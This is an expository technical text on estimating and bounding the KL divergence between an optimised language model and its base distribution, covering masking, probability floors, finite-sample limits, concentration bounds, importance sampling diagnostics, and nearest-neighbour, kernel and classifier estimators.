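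*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes ASAp's remaining distortion to its use of constrained decoding for each output. The paper's method uses rejection sampling instead and prunes prefixes that have already failed, which keeps the sampling exact. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a random chain of revisions that converges to the conditioned distribution. Each revision leaves the conditioned distribution unchanged, so by the data-processing inequality, no revision can increase the chain's KL divergence from that distribution. A chain that starts from an output sampled with masking therefore ends no further from the conditioned distribution than masking alone, however early it stops.

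Reddy and colleagues reduce the KL divergence caused by masking by letting the model write an unconstrained draft first and then giving it the draft as context for the formatted answer, which makes the required format more probable. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small model's rate of correct, valid answers rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. But the reduction in KL is relative to a model that has already read the draft, so it is of little use for checking a budget set relative to the base model answering directly.

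### Dealing with the zeros

Developers can avoid many accidental infinite divergences by declaring the deployed sampler, with its settings, as the base. This suits format constraints because the same mask applies to both models. Alpay and Senturk prove that the mask depends only on which texts are valid, not on how someone wrote the grammar. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) gives conditions under which the masked probabilities of complete texts add up to 1. The mask must allow at least one token after every reachable unfinished text, and it must force an ending within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, some of the probability may go to texts that get stuck or never end.

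With top-p, the KL divergence can be infinite even when both models use the same setting, because each model picks its own set of tokens. At p = 0.9, a base with probabilities 0.92 and 0.08 keeps one token, while an optimised model with 0.85 and 0.15 keeps both. The KL from the optimised model to the base is then infinite, although the second token's probability has less than doubled. Restricting the optimised model to the base's set keeps the KL finite, but requires running both models.

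Changing the declared base also changes which distribution people need to trust. In the two-token example, the masked base produces the valid output beginning with A 90 per cent of the time, while the original base produces it 0.9 per cent of the time, so tests of the original would be poor evidence that the masked base is safe.

Another remedy is a probability floor, a small amount added to every probability before rescaling. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) added 10^-8 to both distributions when they compared language models' probability estimates with published tables in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. With that floor, the divergence is about 18.4 nats if P always produces a token that the base never produces. A floor of 10^-12 would make it 27.6, and nothing about either system determines which floor is right.

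A floor on the base probabilities can also hide the most important outcome, a token that the base rules out. Any finite KL budget forbids a token with exactly zero base probability, but if a floor raises that probability to 10^-8, a 10-nat budget allows the token up to about 58 per cent of the time.

The floor may also replace missing data. In one test, Nafar and colleagues assigned zero to any answer missing from the 20 that the interface returned. Those 20 typically held about 99 per cent of the probability, so a missing answer could have had a probability near 1 per cent, for a penalty of 4.6 nats instead of 18.4.

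The floor gives a meaningful KL if the base really samples with it, but sampling with it can spoil the text. Adding 10^-8 to the probability of each of 50,000 tokens would put at least one random token in about four out of ten 1,000-token texts. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes a severe case in older models that predicted each word from counts of short phrases. Developers smoothed these models to avoid infinite scores, but smoothing with a uniform distribution made them write nonsense, because one odd word left the model with a history that was absent from its training data.

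*Sparse Text Generation* also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture. It is always finite, with a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so it is convenient for comparing samplers. Like total variation distance, though, it is unsuitable for limiting harm. If P matches Q except that 1 per cent of the probability has moved to a catastrophic output that never occurs under Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0035 nats.

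For a safety argument, it is better to report two numbers: the probability s that P produces an output the base distribution Q could never produce, and the divergence D of P's remaining outputs from Q. If D is a max-divergence, a harm with probability b under the base has probability at most s + (1 − s) × e^D × b under P. With s = 0.001, D = 10 nats and b = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 per cent. The probability s has to refer to whole outputs, since a 1 per cent chance per token of leaving the base's support would put about 99 per cent of 500-token answers outside it. It also needs separate evidence, because outputs the base could never produce can be too rare to appear in the sample.

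## What a finite sample can and cannot guarantee

An output too rare to appear in a sample can still add a lot to KL(P||Q) if its log ratio is very large, so a high-confidence bound has to allow for such outputs.

### Rare outputs with large log ratios

Very negative log ratios are always rare under P. Outputs with a log ratio below −t are less than e^(−t) times as likely under P as under Q, so their total probability under P is less than e^(−t). The probability of large positive log ratios has no such limit, because P can often produce outputs that Q almost never produces, and the log ratio of a text can grow with its length.

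Suppose an optimised model writes one particular 1,000-token text in one answer out of 10,000. If the base gives each token a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, the text's log ratio is about 5,000 nats. The text adds 5,000/10,000, or 0.5 nats, to the KL divergence. A quantity is heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values account for much of its average or spread.

A sample of 10,000 outputs contains no copy of this text about 37 per cent of the time. The average log ratio is then 0.5 nats too low. The sample's standard deviation doesn't reveal the error, because it reflects only the ordinary outputs, while this text alone raises the true standard deviation to about 50 nats.

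### Lower bounds stop at ln N

An auditor who wants to show that a system has moved far from its base needs a lower bound on the divergence. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on such bounds when P is known completely but Q is known only through N samples, with N at least two. If a procedure's lower bound on KL(P||Q) is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q, then the bound it returns is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For a million samples, ln N is 13.8 nats, so with δ = 0.01 the bound can exceed that value at most 4 per cent of the time, even if the true divergence is hundreds of nats.

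The proof compares Q with a decoy that is hard to tell apart from it:

1. Let Q′ be a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N.
2. Every output is at least 1/N times as likely under Q′ as under P. No log ratio between P and Q′ exceeds ln N, so KL(P||Q′) is at most ln N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, all N draws from Q′ come from its Q part. This probability is at least 1/4 and approaches 37 per cent for large N. In that case, the sample has the same distribution as N draws from Q.
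4. The procedure may exceed ln N on samples from Q′ with probability at most δ, because there any larger answer is wrong. If it exceeded ln N on samples from Q more than 4δ of the time, it would do so on samples from Q′ more than δ of the time. It therefore cannot.

An auditor can come close to this limit. Suppose every output of P contains a certain phrase and none of a million samples from Q does. With 95 per cent confidence, the phrase's rate under Q is below three in a million. By the data-processing inequality, KL(P||Q) is then at least ln(1,000,000/3), or 12.7 nats. Kishino and colleagues reported a median divergence of about 270 nats per passage for fine-tuning, and certifying a lower bound that high would take about 10^117 samples from Q.

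The limit applies to every lower bound of this kind, including those from a trained classifier, but not to estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested one such estimate in a synthetic problem where the true divergence was 106.3 nats. After 3,000 training steps with 128 samples each, the estimate was 104.2. When they applied the method to randomly paired sentences and translations, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.6 bits. Such an estimate can be accurate, but no one can tell from the number alone whether it is too high or too low.

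### Upper bounds need an assumption

A safety argument needs an upper bound on KL(P||Q), and its samples come from P, the deployed system. Without further assumptions, those samples cannot provide the bound, even if Q is known completely. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) proves that no finite number of samples is enough to distinguish P = Q from a KL(P||Q) above a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, Q always returns A, and P either does the same or returns B with some tiny probability p. If P can return B, the divergence is infinite, but observing B takes about 1/p samples.

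Their proof uses an output that is impossible under Q, but a base with no zero probabilities would not avoid the problem. This follows from applying McAllester and Stratos's mixture argument to P instead of Q. Neither paper contains this version, but the steps are short.

Mixing some other behaviour R into any system P at weight 1/N gives a new system P′. With probability at least 1/4, N samples from P′ include no draw from R, in which case they have the same distribution as N samples from P. But KL(P′||Q) is at least KL(R||Q)/N − ln 2, because mixing two distributions lowers their weighted average divergence from Q by at most ln 2. KL(P′||Q) can therefore exceed any number K if R is improbable enough under Q.

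A valid procedure must return at least K on samples from P′ with probability at least 1 − δ. By the same reasoning as in step 4, it must also return at least K on samples from P with probability at least 1 − 4δ. K can be as large as we like, so the bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if P equals Q.

A language model with no length limit assigns arbitrarily small probability to some texts, so a suitable R always exists. In practice, output length limits how much divergence a sample can miss. A behaviour with probability 1/10,000 could go unnoticed in 10,000 samples, but it would need a log ratio of 100,000 nats to add 10 nats to the divergence. A 20,000-token text at 5 nats per token would reach that ratio.

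Computing P(x) and Q(x) for each sampled output does not solve the problem, because two systems can agree on every output in the sample, including its probability, and differ only in the remaining 1/10,000 of cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a more general result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, which states that if a confidence interval for an average is valid for every distribution, and the averaged quantity is unbounded, then the interval's expected length is infinite. KL(P||Q) is an average of this kind, because the log ratio has no upper limit.

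Max-divergence is at least as hard to verify. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, studied guarantees that an algorithm's output distribution barely changes when one person's data changes. The strictest form limits the max-divergence between the two output distributions. They proved that no finite number of samples can verify this limit for an unknown algorithm, because an event of tiny probability can make the ratio between its probabilities under the two distributions arbitrarily large. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that estimation is impossible without assumptions for this form and for a version based on Rényi divergence. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee or the algorithm's owner must reveal more.

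### Leaving out a small fraction of outputs

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about how large rare log ratios can be. If an evaluator samples N outputs from P, computes their log ratios and finds none above D, then with 99 per cent confidence the total probability s of outputs with log ratios above D is at most 4.6/N. If s were larger, the sample would contain at least one such output more than 99 per cent of the time. The bound still holds if D is set to the largest log ratio in the sample.

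As in the earlier limit for outputs the base could never produce, a harm with probability b under the base has probability at most s + e^D × b under P. With 10,000 samples, D = 5 nats and b = one in a million, the limit is 0.046 per cent + 0.015 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent. The limit also covers harms that nobody would recognise in the samples, as long as their base probability is known to be low.

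Since s cannot be smaller than 4.6/N, 10,000 samples cannot show that an unknown harm is rarer than about one in 2,000. Reducing s to one in a million takes at least 4.6 million samples. The guarantee covers only prompts sampled the same way as those in the test.

Gilbert and McMillan similarly found that a finite sample can verify a privacy guarantee only if the guarantee is allowed to fail on a small fraction of the probability. Their verifier cannot compute probabilities and has to count how often each output occurs, so the sample size grows with the number of possible outputs. It also grows as one over the square of the allowed error, which they consider infeasibly large for the failure probabilities of around 10^(−8) that are usual in privacy work.

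### What assumptions about the log ratio buy

A bound on the average itself becomes possible if the log ratio lies in a known interval. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

R × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where R is the width of the interval. For an interval of 20 nats, 10,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.30 nats. Only the upper end of the interval needs an assumption. Replacing every log ratio below −10 with −10 raises the true average by at most e^(−10), or 0.00005 nats, since very negative ratios are so rare.

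An upper bound on how far the outputs have moved has to come from outside the sample. Sometimes it follows from the rule that selected the outputs, with no need for samples. It can also come from a minimum probability in the base distribution. McAllester and Stratos note that a language model's log loss is bounded if the model ultimately falls back on a uniform distribution over characters.

Such a limit is loose for long texts. If the base samples with the earlier floor of 10^(−8) on every token, the log ratio for a 500-token answer can reach 9,200 nats. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 samples is then 140 nats, and reducing it to 0.3 nats would take about two billion samples.

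Variance-based bounds do better when most log ratios are close together. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample's own variance V, and its margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)).

The second term allows for extreme values that the sample missed, and it shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N. With 10,000 samples and a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, roughly the figure for a single output in Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the margin is 0.14 nats for a 20-nat interval and 11.5 nats for the 9,200-nat limit. Reducing the larger margin to 0.3 nats would take about 400,000 samples.

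No method can remove the second term entirely. A behaviour with probability 4.6/10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. If its log ratio is 9,200 nats, it adds 4.2 nats to the divergence, and a bound valid at 99 per cent confidence must allow for about that much.

Median-of-means needs a known upper limit σ on the standard deviation of the log ratio, but not on the log ratio itself. For 99 per cent confidence with 10,000 samples, one can split the sample into 37 groups of 270, average each group, and take the median of the 37 averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each average is within 2σ/√270 of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the averages are, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

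| What is known about the log ratio | Method | Margin with 10,000 samples, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It lies in a 20-nat interval | Hoeffding | 0.30 nats |
| The same, and the sample standard deviation is 3.6 | Empirical Bernstein | 0.14 nats |
| It is at most 9,200 nats | Hoeffding | 140 nats |
| The same, and the sample standard deviation is 3.6 | Empirical Bernstein | 11.5 nats |
| Its true standard deviation is at most 3.6 | Median-of-means | 0.44 nats |
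| Its true standard deviation is at most 50 | Median-of-means | 6.1 nats |
| Nothing | Any | Infinite |

The standard deviation used in median-of-means cannot be estimated from the same sample. In the earlier example, a sample without the 5,000-nat text might give an estimate of 3.6 when the true value is about 50. Median-of-means also tends to discount the outputs that matter most for safety. Even if a few of the 37 groups contain the 5,000-nat text, the median barely changes, so the estimate is still about 0.5 nats too low. The guarantee still holds because the margin for σ = 50 is much larger than this error.

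*Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) treats the same two kinds of assumption, a known range and a known limit on a moment (an average of some power of the quantity). To decide whether the data rule out an average as high as x, it uses the smallest KL divergence from the data's distribution to any allowed distribution whose average is at least x. Without such an assumption, moving an arbitrarily small amount of probability far enough out raises the average to any level, so this divergence is zero for every x and the data cannot rule out high averages.

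### Small sets of outputs

Even with only a few possible outputs, an upper bound requires the base to give every output at least some known probability β. The log ratio is then at most ln(1/β). Daskalakis and colleagues' example with two outputs shows that having few outputs isn't enough.

Gilbert and McMillan give sample sizes for checking a max-divergence limit to within α when the algorithm's owner supplies an untrusted description of the output probabilities. If each of n possible outputs has probability at least β, a number of samples proportional to ln n/(α²β²) is enough, and at least a number proportional to 1/(βα²) is necessary. Ignoring constant factors, these are about 460 million and 100,000 samples for 100 outputs, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1. For whole texts, β is so small that collecting either number of samples is infeasible.

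Total variation distance is easier to test. Daskalakis and colleagues report that, if Q is known, distinguishing P = Q from a total variation distance of at least ε takes a number of samples proportional to √n/ε², where n is the number of possible outputs. For GPT-2's ten-token texts, √n is about 3 × 10^23. If the test must also accept systems that are merely close to Q in KL divergence, the requirement rises to at least the order of n/log n. Optimised systems are never identical to their base, so testing them requires this tolerance.

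Higher confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Repeating a test and taking the majority result multiplies the sample size by a factor proportional to ln(1/δ). *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that needs fewer samples when both distributions are known only from samples. When n is very large, its sample size grows only as the cube root of ln(1/δ).

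These tests suit coarse summaries, such as which of 100 topics an answer is about, but a matching distribution of topics does not limit the divergence between the full texts.

### How many samples importance sampling needs

Importance sampling uses samples from Q to estimate how P behaves. A developer could use it to estimate a new system's rate of harm without sampling from that system, if the ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) can be computed. Each sampled output x has weight w(x), and the estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful outputs divided by the number of samples. The estimate is unbiased if Q can produce everything that P can, but a few outputs with huge weights may determine the result.

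*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(KL(P||Q)) samples are necessary and sufficient when the log ratio stays close to its average under P. A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 samples, and 20 nats requires about 485 million.

The sample size needed for importance sampling has a cut-off at about exp(KL), measured on the logarithmic scale. With exp(KL + t) samples, the expected error is small once t is well above the typical fluctuation of the log ratio. With exp(KL − t) samples, the method probably fails even to estimate the average of the constant 1. That estimate is the average weight, which comes out well below 1 because the samples missed the outputs with large weights.

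If the log ratio of a 20-nat system has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, a shift of one standard deviation either way multiplies or divides the estimated sample size of exp(20), about 485 million, by about 90. The estimate then ranges from about 5 million to over 40 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their error bounds tight, so exp(KL) is a guide to the order of magnitude, not a recommended sample size.

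A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that importance sampling can measure a rare harm. In the earlier example, a dangerous output has probability one in a million under Q and one in a thousand under P, and the KL divergence is 0.006 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that estimating a rare event's probability to within a small relative error takes about exp(KL(P_A||Q)) samples, where P_A is P restricted to the event. Here P_A always produces the dangerous output, so the estimate takes about a million samples from Q. Sampling directly from P would produce the output about once per thousand draws.

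### The chi-squared criterion

Many practitioners judge importance sampling by its variance. The average weight of N samples has variance χ²(P||Q)/N, where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the mean weight under P, minus 1. A small variance therefore requires many more than χ² samples. Since exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ², this criterion never requires appreciably fewer samples than one based on exp(KL).

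Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the KL and chi-squared criteria for a base that flips a fair coin 100 times and a target that flips a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads 100 times. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the KL criterion gives a sample size of about 3,700, though fluctuations in the log weight could change this by a large factor. The chi-squared criterion gives 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. The difference comes from sequences with unusually many heads, which have enormous weights but are rare even under the target.

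Sanz-Alonso (2016) argues in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* that if χ² is finite, about χ² samples are necessary for accuracy over a class of quantities that includes the weight itself. If χ² is infinite but KL is finite, the relevant figure is exp(KL). A harm rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the smaller figure, exp(KL), is usually the relevant one for estimating it, subject to the point about rare events.

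The logarithm also follows from his argument. When the weights of N samples are rescaled to add up to 1, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most ln N, reached when one sample has all the weight. A set of N weighted samples therefore cannot represent a distribution more than about ln N nats from Q. The same ln N limits McAllester and Stratos's lower bounds.

An estimate of χ² can be far off when it depends on rare draws. Sanz-Alonso used 100 million random draws to estimate χ² for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 3.5 apart, and reported a necessary sample size of about 10^4. The exact χ² is e^(12.25) − 1, which gives about 173,000 in his formula. His estimate was probably too low because the average depends mostly on draws near 7, and a standard normal distribution produces a value above 7 less than once in 500 billion draws.

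The variance and KL criteria can also give the same growth rates for the sample size. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) reports this for importance samplers of events that become rarer as the noise in a system falls. The criteria differed there only in constants and in the assumptions they required.

### Why diagnostics can look healthy

In practice, people often check importance sampling by computing an effective sample size from the weights:

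ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals N if all the weights are the same and falls toward 1 if one weight makes up nearly all of the total. A value of 50 from 10,000 samples means the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 50 direct draws from P. For cases where χ² is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests a version that divides N by the exponential of the KL divergence of the rescaled weights from equal weights.

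A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the estimate, but a high one is not enough to trust it. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, Q chooses evenly among a million outputs, while P chooses one special output about half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. The special output has a weight of about 500,000, and every other output has a weight of about 1/2. A sample of 10,000 outputs from Q misses the special one 99 per cent of the time. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000, although the sample leaves out about half of P's probability.

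The same example shows why the fluctuation term matters. The KL divergence alone, 6.2 nats, gives an estimate of about 500 samples. But the log ratio is −0.7 half the time and 13.1 the other half, so its standard deviation is 6.9 nats. Adding that to the KL gives 13.1 nats, or about 500,000 samples, which is much closer to the number needed to find the special output.

Checking the average weight helps here, since it should be 1 and is only 0.5. The check is unavailable if the ratio is known only up to a constant, which is common when P is defined by a score. It is also too weak to detect rare harms. If the dangerous output has probability one in a thousand under P, a sample that misses it has an average weight of 0.999, and ordinary variation easily hides the 0.001 gap.

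Estimating the variance from the sample has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever P and Q are. The proof's sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is a conceptual objection. In the coin example, though, the estimated standard deviation misrepresented the actual error, staying fairly small at every sample size up to a million.

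They propose a different check, which is the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. A value below a threshold such as 0.01 suggests the sample is large enough. This check detected the problem in the coin example at small sample sizes. But with the special output above, the share is usually 1/10,000, which is below the threshold, so the check fails there too, as they point out.

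The Pareto tail diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest few hundred weights and estimates its shape parameter k. A larger k means a heavier tail. The variance of the weights is infinite if k is above 0.5, and practitioners commonly treat estimates as unreliable if k is above about 0.7. The diagnostic can reveal a risk of extreme weights that the sample does not yet contain, because the fitted tail extends beyond the largest weight observed.

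The extrapolation fails when the missing outputs are unlike the ones in the sample. A behaviour that an optimised model learned from a flawed reward may resemble nothing in the base's ordinary output, in which case the sampled weights give no sign of it. In the example of the million outputs, the weights have no tail to fit until the special output appears, whereas a sample of 10,000 from P would contain that output about 5,000 times.

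## Estimates from samples alone: nearest neighbours, kernels and classifiers

A customer who buys text or images from two services usually receives only the outputs, so any estimate of KL(P||Q) has to come from comparing two sets of samples. Counting how often each output occurs does not work for long texts. As Zhao and Lai (2020) explain in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, an estimate from raw counts can be infinite at any sample size, because an output in one sample may be missing from the other. Almost every long text in a sample from P would be missing from the sample from Q. The methods below therefore use similar outputs as evidence about each other.

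### Nearest neighbours

Suppose that each output is a point in d-dimensional space, such as a list of d numbers describing an image. Samples lie close together where the density is high. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú built an estimator on this fact in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. Take N samples from P and M from Q. For each sample x_i from P, let ε_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples from P, and let ν_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the samples from Q. The estimate is

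(d/N) Σ ln(ν_i/ε_i) + ln(M/(N − 1)).

The formula compares two rough density estimates. A ball of radius ε_i around x_i contains k of the other N − 1 samples from P, so the density of P there is roughly k/(N − 1) divided by the ball's volume. The density of Q is likewise roughly k/M divided by the volume of a ball of radius ν_i. Volume is proportional to the radius to the power d, and k cancels, so the log density ratio at x_i is about d ln(ν_i/ε_i) + ln(M/(N − 1)).

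For example, let P be uniform between 1 and 2 and Q uniform between 0 and 3, so the true KL divergence is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Suppose the samples from P are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the samples from Q are 0.2, 1.0, 2.2 and 2.6, and k is 1.

| Sample from P | ε | ν | ln(ν/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.288 |

The last column averages 0.536. Adding ln(4/2), or 0.693, gives an estimate of 1.23 nats. If the second sample from Q had been 1.4 instead of 1.0, the estimate would have been 0.33, so estimates from so few samples are very unreliable. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú prove that the error approaches zero as the number of samples from each distribution grows.

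### Why the bias grows with dimension

The formula treats each density as constant inside its ball. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, attribute the bias of a closely related estimator mainly to changes in density at the smallest scale that the sample can resolve. That scale grows quickly with dimension. A million evenly spread points are a millionth apart on a line of length 1, but about 10^(−0.06), or 0.87, apart in a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The nearest neighbour is then almost a full side length away, and the density can change a great deal over that distance.

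Zhao and Lai showed that the bias shrinks at least as fast as (ln n/n)^(1/d), where n is the smaller sample size and d is the dimension, if both distributions cover a bounded region and their densities stay above some minimum there. Most of the bias comes from the edges of the region, where part of the ball lies outside and the formula underestimates the density. In simulations with uniform distributions, the bias fell as n^(−1.01) in one dimension, n^(−0.51) in two and n^(−0.34) in three. At those rates, cutting the bias to a tenth would take about 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many samples, respectively.

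For smooth distributions such as the normal, Zhao and Lai's bound on the bias shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d + 2)). At that rate, halving the bias in 64 dimensions takes about 8.6 billion (2^33) times as many samples. The bias can shrink faster if the data vary in only a few directions. Zhao and Lai also prove minimax lower bounds, which limit how well any method can do on the hardest distributions in a class. These nearly match the nearest-neighbour rates, so an analyst who knows nothing more about P and Q cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better method.

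Even these rates hold only under restrictions on the distributions. Zhao and Lai give the example of a uniform Q and a P whose density is a staircase with m steps. Since m can exceed any sample size, no estimator converges at a guaranteed rate for all such distributions.

Their variance bound also requires P's density never to exceed some constant C times Q's, which is equivalent to a max-divergence of at most ln C. Two normal distributions with different means violate this condition. In three-dimensional simulations of that case, the variance fell as n^(−0.81), compared with about 1/n when the condition held.

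### Nearly separated data

Nearest-neighbour estimates also fail when P lies in a very thin region. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) shows that a popular class of nearest-neighbour estimators needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

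For example, let u be uniform between 0 and 1, and let v equal u plus noise about a millionth wide. Under P, the points (u, v) lie in a thin strip along the diagonal of a square. Under Q, u and v are independent and the points fill the square. The true divergence is about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. With N samples from each distribution, neighbouring P samples are about 1/N apart along the strip, while the nearest Q sample to a P sample is about 1/√N away. The formula gives 2 ln(√N), which is ln N. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is about 9.2 nats, and it would be the same if the strip were a thousand times thinner. The strip's width affects the estimate only once neighbouring P samples are closer together than the strip is wide, which takes about a million samples.

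Gao and colleagues corrected for this by allowing the density to vary within each neighbourhood. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) instead fits a normal distribution around each point. Both corrections depend on the neighbourhood having a simple shape.

### Kernel density estimates

Kernel density estimation places a small bump, such as a narrow normal curve, on each sample and averages the bumps. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth. A plug-in estimate of KL divergence computes this density for P and for Q, then averages the log of their ratio over samples from P. *Strongly Consistent of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimator and Tests for Model Selection* (Ngom, Djibril Moussa and Nkurunziza, 2018) proves that, for one-dimensional data, a KL estimate of this general kind converges to the true value. The paper uses a density estimate with reduced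 bias, whose mean squared error falls as n^(−8/9) with n samples instead of the usual n^(−4/5).

The bandwidth can determine the answer when the samples are far apart. If a sample from P lies ten bandwidths from the nearest sample from Q, normal bumps make Q's estimated density there about e^(−50) of its peak. Doubling the bandwidth raises that to e^(−12.5) and lowers the log ratio by more than 37 nats on the same data. The probability floors discussed earlier have the same weakness.

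### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids dividing by a density. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores the similarity of two outputs, for example 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent samples from P, and y and y′ are independent samples from Q. MMD is zero if outputs from P are, on average, as similar to outputs from Q as outputs from the same distribution are to one another. For many common kernels, this happens only if P and Q are equal.

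MMD also equals the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over a set of smooth functions that the kernel defines. These averages are easy to estimate when the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, because no sample can then contribute an extreme value. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the dimension. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly use kernel discrepancies in place of KL to compare generators whose probabilities they cannot compute. Auditors also use MMD to test whether two sets of outputs come from the same model.

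As with total variation distance, a small MMD does not imply a small KL divergence. If 1 per cent of the probability moves to an output that Q never produces, a kernel with values between 0 and 1 gives an MMD of at most 0.01 × √2, about 0.014. The kernel averages measure how much probability has moved and how dissimilar the new outputs are, but not how improbable they were under Q.

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, KL(P||Q) is at least MMD², so a large MMD implies some divergence. But MMD² never exceeds 2, so this inequality can never show a divergence of more than 2 nats.

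### Reading the log ratio from a classifier

A classifier can estimate the density ratio without estimating either density. Take equal numbers of samples from P and Q, and train a classifier to output c(x), the probability that x came from P. The best possible classifier has

c(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)).

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of samples from P and Q gives the true probability c that an output x came from P. Its logit, ln(c/(1 − c)), then equals ln(P(x)/Q(x)). If an output is three times as likely under P as under Q, c is 0.75 and the logit is ln 3, or about 1.10. The KL estimate is the average logit over samples from P that the developer kept out of training.

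Many neural estimators use an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan instead. For any function T of the output,

KL(P||Q) ≥ (average of T under P) − ln(average of e^T under Q).

The two sides are equal when T is the log density ratio, because e^T is then P(x)/Q(x), which averages 1 under Q, so the second term is zero. A developer trains a neural network T to make the right-hand side as large as possible and reports the resulting value.

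The inequality holds for exact averages, but a developer has only samples. Suppose every output from P contains a certain phrase, one in a million outputs from Q contains it, and the distributions are otherwise the same. The true divergence is 13.8 nats. Let T be 100 for outputs with the phrase and 0 for all others. With exact averages, the right-hand side is 100 − ln(e^100/1,000,000), which is also 13.8. But a sample of 10,000 outputs from Q has about a 99 per cent chance of not containing the phrase, in which case the average of e^T is 1, its log is 0, and the estimate is 100 nats. Replacing 100 with 1,000 would raise the estimate to 1,000 nats, and testing on new samples would probably not reveal the mistake.

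An ordinary classifier fails less obviously when the samples are easy to separate. If it gives every sample from P a logit of 10, its average training loss on those samples is about 0.000045. At a logit of 200, the loss is practically zero. Both settings classify every sample correctly and their losses barely differ, so whether the estimate is 10 or 200 nats depends mostly on when training stops and how the developer limits the size of the network's outputs. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem.

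A classifier that separates the samples can still give a valid lower bound, as a phrase found only in P's outputs did earlier. If it labels all 10,000 new outputs from P as P, and none of 10,000 new outputs from Q as P, then KL(P||Q) is at least 8.1 nats with 90 per cent confidence. The ln N limit for a sample of this size is 9.2 nats.

### Telescoping

Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers usually worked well below about 20 nats and were often severely inaccurate above it. But this threshold is a rule of thumb. In their simplest example, P and Q are normal distributions centred on 0, with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1, and the KL divergence is only 13.3 nats. A classifier with a single adjustable parameter was still far from the correct answer after training on 10,000 samples from each, and its error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

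Their solution was to insert intermediate distributions between P and Q. If M₁ and M₂ are two such distributions, then

ln(P/Q) = ln(P/M₁) + ln(M₁/M₂) + ln(M₂/Q).

Each pair of neighbouring distributions is hard to tell apart, so a classifier has to learn the ratio accurately to do well. For numerical data, Rhodes and colleagues made the intermediate samples by blending a sample from P with one from Q, gradually increasing the share of Q. For discrete data, they copied some positions from one sample and the rest from the other.

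In the example with two normal distributions, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On 320-dimensional normal data, telescoping accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, while single classifiers became very inaccurate above 20 nats. It also estimated a mutual information of about 35 nats between grids of handwritten characters.

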